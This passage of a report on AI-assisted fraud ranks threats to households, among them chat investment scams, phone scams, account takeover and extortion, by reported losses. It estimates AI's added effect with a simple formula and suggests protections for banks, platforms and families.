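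Banks can limit transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges instead. NatWest, a large British bank, has capped them at £1,000 a day and £5,000 in 30 days since March 2023. A victim who would have sent £50,000 in a week needs most of a year to send it under that cap, which leaves time for them to have doubts or for a relative to notice. Losses through exchanges rose anyway, partly because customers can use another bank with looser limits. The cap also restricts people who want to buy Bitcoin and aren't being scammed.

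### Honest customers and careless ones

Delays and checks mostly affect honest payments, because scams are rare. In the year after the refund rule began, £116 of every £1 million sent through the main British transfer system went to scammers. If a bank held back 1% of the money and caught 60% of the scams, it would delay £10,000 to stop about £70 of fraud, or more than £140 for each pound saved. This can still be worthwhile because a short wait does most people little harm, but a hold on a house deposit can be expensive. Frontier Economics found that the extra checks fell mainly on higher-risk payments, and it saw no sign that people were using bank transfers less.

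The rule costs banks and other payment firms an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year in extra prevention and administration. Subtracting this from the £73 million fall in scams leaves a gain of £17 million to £29 million. Frontier Economics then adds £18 million for prevented scams that victims would have reported later, and subtracts £39 million on the assumption that the rule caused the whole rise in international scams. The result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. The calculation assumes that scams would have stayed at their 2023 level without the rule. If AI and online shopping would have pushed them higher, the gain is larger.

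A guaranteed refund could also make people less careful. The regulator sees no sign of this, since banks rejected only 3% of claims for customer carelessness in the first 18 months and 2% in early 2026. But those rates depend on how strictly banks apply the carelessness exception, which banks told Frontier Economics is hard to use. False claims were also rare, at 0.5% of claims by value, although a few banks suspect more than they can prove. FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week* reports a survey by the regulator in which refunded victims said they felt more vigilant, but they may not have acted more carefully.

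The refund rule is unlikely to have made many people less careful so far, mainly because only 24% of consumers knew about it in January 2025. That may change as more people learn about it. Small purchase scams have grown, which could mean that shoppers are taking more chances or that criminals have moved to amounts that banks don't stop. The regulator could learn more by comparing shoppers who know about the refund with those who don't. It plans a formal consultation on changes to the rule in December 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). The Payment Systems Regulator has also promised data by the end of the year on which platforms scammers use to find their victims.

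## Ranking the threats and the protections

Controls on payments and accounts work well against some of these threats but do little against others, so choosing where to start requires comparing the threats in the same units. The table covers the six kinds of attack, with scams that clone a relative's voice and other phone scams in separate rows because their economics differ. The losses are those reported to the FBI in 2025.

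| Threat | Step AI makes cheaper | Was that step holding attackers back? | Evidence that criminals use AI this way | Reported loss | Who is hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized phishing | Researching and writing to each person | Partly, since delivery costs matter more in mass mailings | Weak for research on individuals, stronger for adapting whole campaigns | $216 million | Almost anyone |
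| Romance and investment scams by chat | Weeks of conversation | Probably | Strong, from scam workers and AI developers | $9,578 million | All ages, with the largest losses among people over 60 |
| Phone scams by strangers | Talking to each person | Probably | Weak, mostly laboratory tests | $2,933 million | All ages, but people over 60 lose half the money |
| Cloned relatives | Copying a voice | No, matching families is harder | Good but small, from police cases | $5 million | Families with public recordings |
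| Account takeover | Posing as the bank and searching stolen mailboxes | Partly, since cashing out is also hard | Thin | $360 million | Almost anyone with an online account |
| Software flaws and breaches | Finding flaws and writing exploits | Yes for attacks on organizations, rarely for households | Strong for attacks on organizations | $219 million | Customers, patients and owners of old devices |
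| Extortion | Faking images, chatting and reading stolen files | Partly | Good for fake images, none for bulk searches of private files | $122 million | Teenagers and young adults most often |

Some of these figures are my own groupings of the FBI's categories, so they are approximate.

The romance and investment row combines two of the FBI's crime types and also covers faked celebrity endorsements. The phone row combines fake technical support and government impersonation, which the FBI groups as call-center fraud. The software row combines identity theft, malware and botnet complaints as a rough stand-in for what leaked data and infected devices cost people. It leaves out the "personal data breach" category because many of those complaints were probably about scams.

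In the two largest rows, the work of talking to victims was probably what limited attackers, and victims usually send the money themselves. In the other rows, something else tends to limit attackers, such as the difficulty of moving stolen money or of giving anyone a reason to pay.

The rows also overlap, because a scam victim can then suffer a takeover. Javelin Strategy & Research's *Fraud Losses Stabilize, But AI-Driven Threats Are Eroding Trust* (2026), a summary of the firm's yearly fraud survey, reports that 30% of scam victims gave the scammer banking details such as account numbers or PINs. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026) reports that firms in Britain can't always tell at what point a victim lost control of the account.

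### The formula

Let B be the present yearly loss from a threat. Let s be the share of that loss held back by a step that AI makes cheaper, and m the factor by which that share could grow. The added loss is

A = B × s × (m − 1)

and the total becomes B + A. If B is $100 million, s is 0.5 and m is 2, half of the loss doubles and the other half stays the same, so A is $50 million.

The factor m combines several changes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* splits risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. If the first three rise by 20% each and the damage by 10%, m is 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.1 ≈ 1.9, so modest increases in all four nearly double the risk. The study's experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and the study advises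 against using its exact numbers for decisions. The values of s and m below are assumptions and deserve the same caution.

A protection that removes a fraction r of the loss saves

r × (B + A)

Effort should go first to the protection that prevents the most loss per dollar or hour spent. Ranking protections only by the AI-related harm they prevent would ignore most of their benefit, because a bank that delays a suspicious payment stops the scam whether a person or a program wrote the messages.

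### Romance and investment scams

For these scams, B is $9.58 billion. The middle value of s assumes that half of the loss comes from operations that would take in more if they could hold more conversations, and that the rest is limited by a shortage of skilled closers, laundering capacity or receptive people. The values of m come from the earlier estimates of how much software could cut a scam company's costs, which ranged from 1.4-fold to a ceiling of 7.7-fold. These values assume that operators keep spending the same amount and that each extra conversation earns as much as the existing ones. The second assumption is generous, since the extra victims would tend to be poorer.

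| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| s (assumed) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| m (assumed) | 1.4 | 2 | 3 |
| A | $0.96 billion | $4.79 billion | $14.37 billion |
| B + A | $10.54 billion | $14.37 billion | $23.94 billion |
| Saved if r = 0.2 | $2.1 billion | $2.9 billion | $4.8 billion |

An r of 0.2 is close to the 21% fall in quickly reported scam payments after Britain's refund rule began, although that figure is weak evidence about investment scams. The added loss is 15 times as large in the high column as in the low column, but the saving is only 2.3 times as large, so people who disagree sharply about AI can still agree that the protection is worth buying.

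A detector that recognizes AI-written chat and stops half of the added loss, but no other loss, would save $0.5 billion in the low case, $2.4 billion in the middle case and $7.2 billion in the high case. It would save more than the payment protection only if AI has a very large effect and criminals don't adapt their messages to evade detection.

### Account takeover

B is $360 million in the FBI's data. Much of that figure comes from criminals who pose as bank staff, which takes conversation, so s is larger than for password theft in general. The middle value of m is lower than for chat scams because thieves still have to get the money out. Similarly, cases of fraud through online, telephone and mobile banking in the UK rose by 11% in 2025 but losses fell by 27%, according to UK Finance. The high value of m assumes that thieves mostly manage to get the money out by using wires and cryptocurrency.

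| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| s (assumed) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| m (assumed) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| A | $14 million | $72 million | $504 million |
| B + A | $374 million | $432 million | $863 million |
| Saved if r = 0.5 | $187 million | $216 million | $432 million |

An r of 0.5 assumes that passkeys replace passwords on many accounts but leave weak recovery routes and stolen sessions.

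Chat scams cost 33 times as much as takeovers on the middle values, but it could still make sense to fund passkeys first. Suppose, using invented costs, that a campaign to move people to passkeys cost $20 million, since phones and browsers already support them, and a nationwide system of payment delays cost $1 billion. The campaign would save about $11 per dollar spent and the delays about $3. The example shows only that a smaller threat can come first when its remedy is cheap. Here a country should do both, because each saves more than it costs.

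### The other threats

The remaining rows use the same method, with amounts in millions of dollars. Each set of three values runs from low to high.

| Threat | B | s | m | A (middle) | B + A (middle) | B + A (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance and investment scams | 9,578 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 1.4, 2, 3 | 4,789 | 14,367 | 10,536–23,945 |
| Phone scams by strangers | 2,933 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 1.2, 1.5, 3 | 733 | 3,666 | 3,079–7,332 |
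| Account takeover | 360 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 | 1.2, 1.5, 3 | 72 | 432 | 374–863 |
| Personalized phishing | 216 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 1.25, 1.8, 2.5 | 52 | 268 | 221–410 |
| Software flaws and breaches | 219 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | 1.2, 1.5, 2.5 | 22 | 241 | 223–383 |
| Extortion | 122 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 1.5, 2, 4 | 61 | 184 | 138–398 |
| Cloned relatives | 5 | 0.5, 0.8, 1 | 1.5, 3, 20 | 8 | 13 | 6–100 |

For phishing, m is the measured increase in clicks when emails to university staff with public profiles were personalized, with its confidence interval. The high value for software flaws matches the recent rise in the number of newly exploited flaws each month. Phone scams get a lower middle value than chat scams because nobody has shown AI agents robbing real people in large numbers. The high value for cloned relatives is deliberately extreme, but that threat still ranks last even with a 20-fold increase.

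### Doubling and halving the assumptions

This test halves and doubles the growth, m − 1, because halving m itself could make it less than 1, which would mean that AI reduces crime. Doubling s has the same effect on A as doubling the growth, unless s reaches its limit of 1.

Halving or doubling B, s or the growth for one threat at a time never changes which threats rank first, second and last. Chat scams still rank above phone scams, at $10.5 billion against $7.3 billion, even when chat scams get all their low values and phone scams all their high ones. The two swap places, by a small margin, only if B is half what the complaints suggest for chat scams and twice what they suggest for phone scams.

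The four threats in between are effectively tied. Halving B for account takeover drops it from third to fifth, and doubling B for extortion lifts it from sixth to fourth. Extortion would overtake software flaws if it grew twice as much as assumed.

### From complaints to surveys

Using survey data changes the ranking of threats more than changing the assumptions about AI does. Javelin estimates that account takeover cost Americans more than $15 billion in 2025, compared with $10.7 billion for all scams. It found that scam losses fell by 45% in a year and that romance scams, including those that lead to fake investments, declined by 41%. But investment fraud losses reported to the FBI rose by 32% over the same year.

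The next table shows B + A in billions of dollars, using the middle values of s and m. For the surveys, it assumes that chat scams make up half of all scam losses, as investment fraud does in the FTC's complaints, and that phone scams make up 15%, which matches the FBI's ratio of phone to chat scam losses. As a proxy for the harm from leaked data, the table uses Javelin's $7 billion for accounts that thieves opened in other people's names.

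| Threat | FBI complaints | Gallup for scams, Javelin for the rest | Javelin for everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance and investment scams | 14.4 | 51 | 8.0 |
| Phone scams by strangers | 3.7 | 13 | 2.0 |
| Account takeover | 0.43 | 18 | 18 |
| Breaches | 0.24 | 7.7 | 7.7 |

Account takeover rises to second place under Gallup's estimate of total scam losses and to first under Javelin's. But Javelin's estimate is probably much too low. Javelin found 18 million scam victims, slightly more than Gallup did, so the surveys disagree mainly about the average loss per victim, which is about $590 in Javelin's survey and $4,371 in Gallup's. The FTC alone received reports of $15.9 billion in fraud losses that year, so Javelin's $10.7 billion total could be right only if Javelin defined scams much more narrowly.

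The takeover figure may also be too high for this purpose, because Javelin Strategy & Research's *2026 Identity Fraud Study* (2026) includes takeovers of card accounts, where banks usually refund the losses. Its average is about $2,500 per victim, while the Bureau of Justice Statistics found an average of $670 for misused bank accounts in 2021. Multiplying $670 by the 7.4 million victims that Harrell and Thompson counted gives at most $5 billion. Even with Javelin's numbers, chat scams rank first again if banks refund more than about 55% of takeover losses and chat victims recover nothing.

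British bank records provide a check that doesn't depend on complaints to the police or people's memories. In 2025, investment and romance scams cost £261 million, while remote banking fraud and takeovers of card accounts together cost about £142 million. Losses from chat scams were therefore 1.8 times as large, compared with 27 times in the FBI's complaints. This makes the order of the two threats fairly secure for losses that people bear themselves, but the size of the gap remains uncertain.

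### Severity

Extortion of minors ranks first by the worst harm it does, whatever the value of B. The known suicides among sextortion victims are of teenage boys. Ranking extortion by money lost would wrongly put older victims first, because in the FBI's sextortion complaints people over 60 lost an average of $2,400 and people under 20 lost $115.

Romance and investment scams come second. In 2025 an FBI program called Operation Level Up contacted 3,780 people caught in cryptocurrency investment scams and referred 38 of them, or 1%, for suicide intervention. At that rate, more than 600 of the people who complained to the FBI about such scams that year would have needed that help. The people contacted had just learned that their savings were gone, so the rate may not apply to others, but it suggests that the harm from these scams, like the harm from extortion, goes far beyond money.

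Gallup found that 28% of people in scammed households said the scam had a very negative effect on their mental health, and the Bureau of Justice Statistics found that 10% of identity theft victims were severely distressed. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the results support ranking account takeover below the scams.

### What each group should do first

Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges can do the most to reduce the largest losses. Cryptocurrency was involved in 84% of investment fraud losses reported to the FBI, so limits and delays on a customer's first transfers to an exchange matter more than name checks. Exchanges can also warn people whose payments go to wallets that investigators have linked to scams. Operation Level Up found that 78% of the victims it contacted didn't know they were being scammed, and the FBI estimates that the warnings saved the contacted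 victims $226 million, or about $60,000 each. Nobody can verify how much they would otherwise have sent, but warnings would cost little compared with the savings even if those were a tenth as large.

Speed comes next. In 2025 an FBI team tried to freeze $1.16 billion in 3,900 cases and succeeded with 58% of the money. The FBI notes that a single takeover can involve 50 or more transfers to different accounts at once, so a bank could limit how many new recipients an account can pay in a day. Banks also need warnings that customers believe. Javelin found that 55% of people who ignored a fraud alert thought the alert was a scam. An alert inside the bank's app would be harder to mistake for a scam.

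Platforms should check who pays for financial advertisements and remove networks of fake profiles. To protect teenagers, they should hide friend lists and match known intimate images, even though the money at stake is small. Phone networks can limit bulk calling from new numbers and pass warning signs to banks, as British networks have begun to do.

Device makers should make passkeys the default, protect the recovery process as well as the login, and keep supplying fixes for routers and cameras as long as people are likely to use them. AI developers have less influence over chat scams, but they can look for accounts that run many false personas. Developers of browser assistants should make it a high priority to have the assistants ask before sending money or sharing a login code, because only they can add this protection.

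A household with one hour could spend it like this:

| Minutes | Task | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Set up passkeys for the main email account and the bank, and remove weaker recovery options where possible | Account takeover |
| 15 | Agree that nobody will invest on the advice of someone they met online, or pay after an urgent call, before talking to a chosen relative or friend | Chat scams, phone scams and cloned relatives |
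| 10 | Lower the bank's transfer limit and turn on payment alerts | Scams and account takeover |
| 10 | Turn on automatic updates, check the router and delete unused browser extensions | Software flaws |
| 5 | Tell children that they can report a threat without getting into trouble | Extortion |

Email accounts belong with bank accounts in the first row. In a Javelin Strategy & Research survey of 5,000 Americans, 39% of account takeover victims lost control of a checking account and 23% lost control of an email account.

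Which of the first two tasks should come first depends on refunds. Javelin's $15 billion in takeover losses is $56 per American adult a year, so passkeys that prevented half of those losses would save $28. Half of Gallup's $68 billion is $127 per adult, so an agreement that prevented one chat scam in ten would save $13. But if banks refund 80% of takeover losses, the passkeys save the customer only about $6, less than the agreement does.

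### People for whom the order changes

People known to hold cryptocurrency should put account takeover first, because a patient criminal may find them worth weeks of work. SIM swaps, in which a criminal takes over the victim's phone number, cost victims an average of about $18,000 in 2025. These holders should remove their phone number as a recovery option on their accounts and keep most of their coins in a wallet that isn't connected to the internet.

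The formula measures the wrong thing for journalists and activists, because an attacker may want their sources or location instead of money. Spyware and targeted phishing are their top threats. Security keys, immediate updates and a separate device for sensitive work are worth the inconvenience for them, although most people don't need these measures.

Older people living alone should rank scams conducted by chat or phone as their top threat. These scams made up 72% of the losses that people over 60 reported to the FBI, and someone who lives alone has nobody at home to ask. Some criminals also avoid banks' controls by having victims give gold or cash to a courier or turn cash into cryptocurrency at an ATM. About 725 people reported courier scams, with average losses of $430,000, and people over 60 accounted for two-thirds of the losses through cryptocurrency ATMs. It helps if a trusted person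 receives the bank's alerts and also calls every week.

Extortion should rank first for teenagers. It made up 39% of complaints to the FBI from people aged 17 or younger, with an average loss of $91. Investment fraud would rank first by money lost, even for teenagers, because 237 complaints accounted for $4.7 million. Victims this young most often paid with gift cards or payment apps, so delays on bank transfers would rarely help.

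### Can past losses guide a fast-moving technology?

Losses in the FBI's phishing category rose from $19 million in 2023 to $216 million in 2025. If they kept growing at that rate, they would reach $2.5 billion in 2027 and exceed the losses from every threat except the two largest. Part of the increase probably reflects a change in how analysts sort complaints, because phishing complaints from people over 60 rose from 2,856 to 48,064 between 2023 and 2025 while the total for all ages fell by a third.

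The formula also shows how much the other threats would have to grow to change the order. With the middle values of s, phone scams would need m = 5.5 to match the present loss from chat scams, even if chat scams stopped growing. Account takeover would need m = 65 and extortion m = 155. A 5.5-fold increase in phone scams is conceivable if AI agents learn to work on real victims, so phone scams could move from second place to first. The increases in account takeover and extortion would require something far beyond cheaper labor, such as a way to empty bank accounts that no bank could reverse.

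The objection is stronger for the four threats in the middle, because one unusual year could reorder them. That is a reason to recalculate the ranking every year and to favor protections that cover several threats, whose value depends less on guessing which threat will grow. Past losses are still worth using because they are the best available evidence of where criminals can already get money out. In anecdotal feedback, British firms also told Open Banking Limited that fraud was becoming more sophisticated but not changing fundamentally.

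### Is reported AI use too small to matter?

Complaints that mention AI account for only 4% of the losses reported to the FBI. If AI adds nothing in the future, A is zero for every threat, but the top three threats keep their ranks, which depend mainly on B. A protection that removes a fifth of chat scams would still save $1.9 billion a year. Passkeys, payment delays and advertiser checks would be worth having even without language models.

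The objection does weaken the case for protections that are useful only if criminals use AI, such as deepfake detectors for every phone. Using the middle values, calls that imitate a relative's voice cost $13 million a year, so a detector that stopped half of them would save $6.5 million a year, or about two cents for each of the 267 million American adults.
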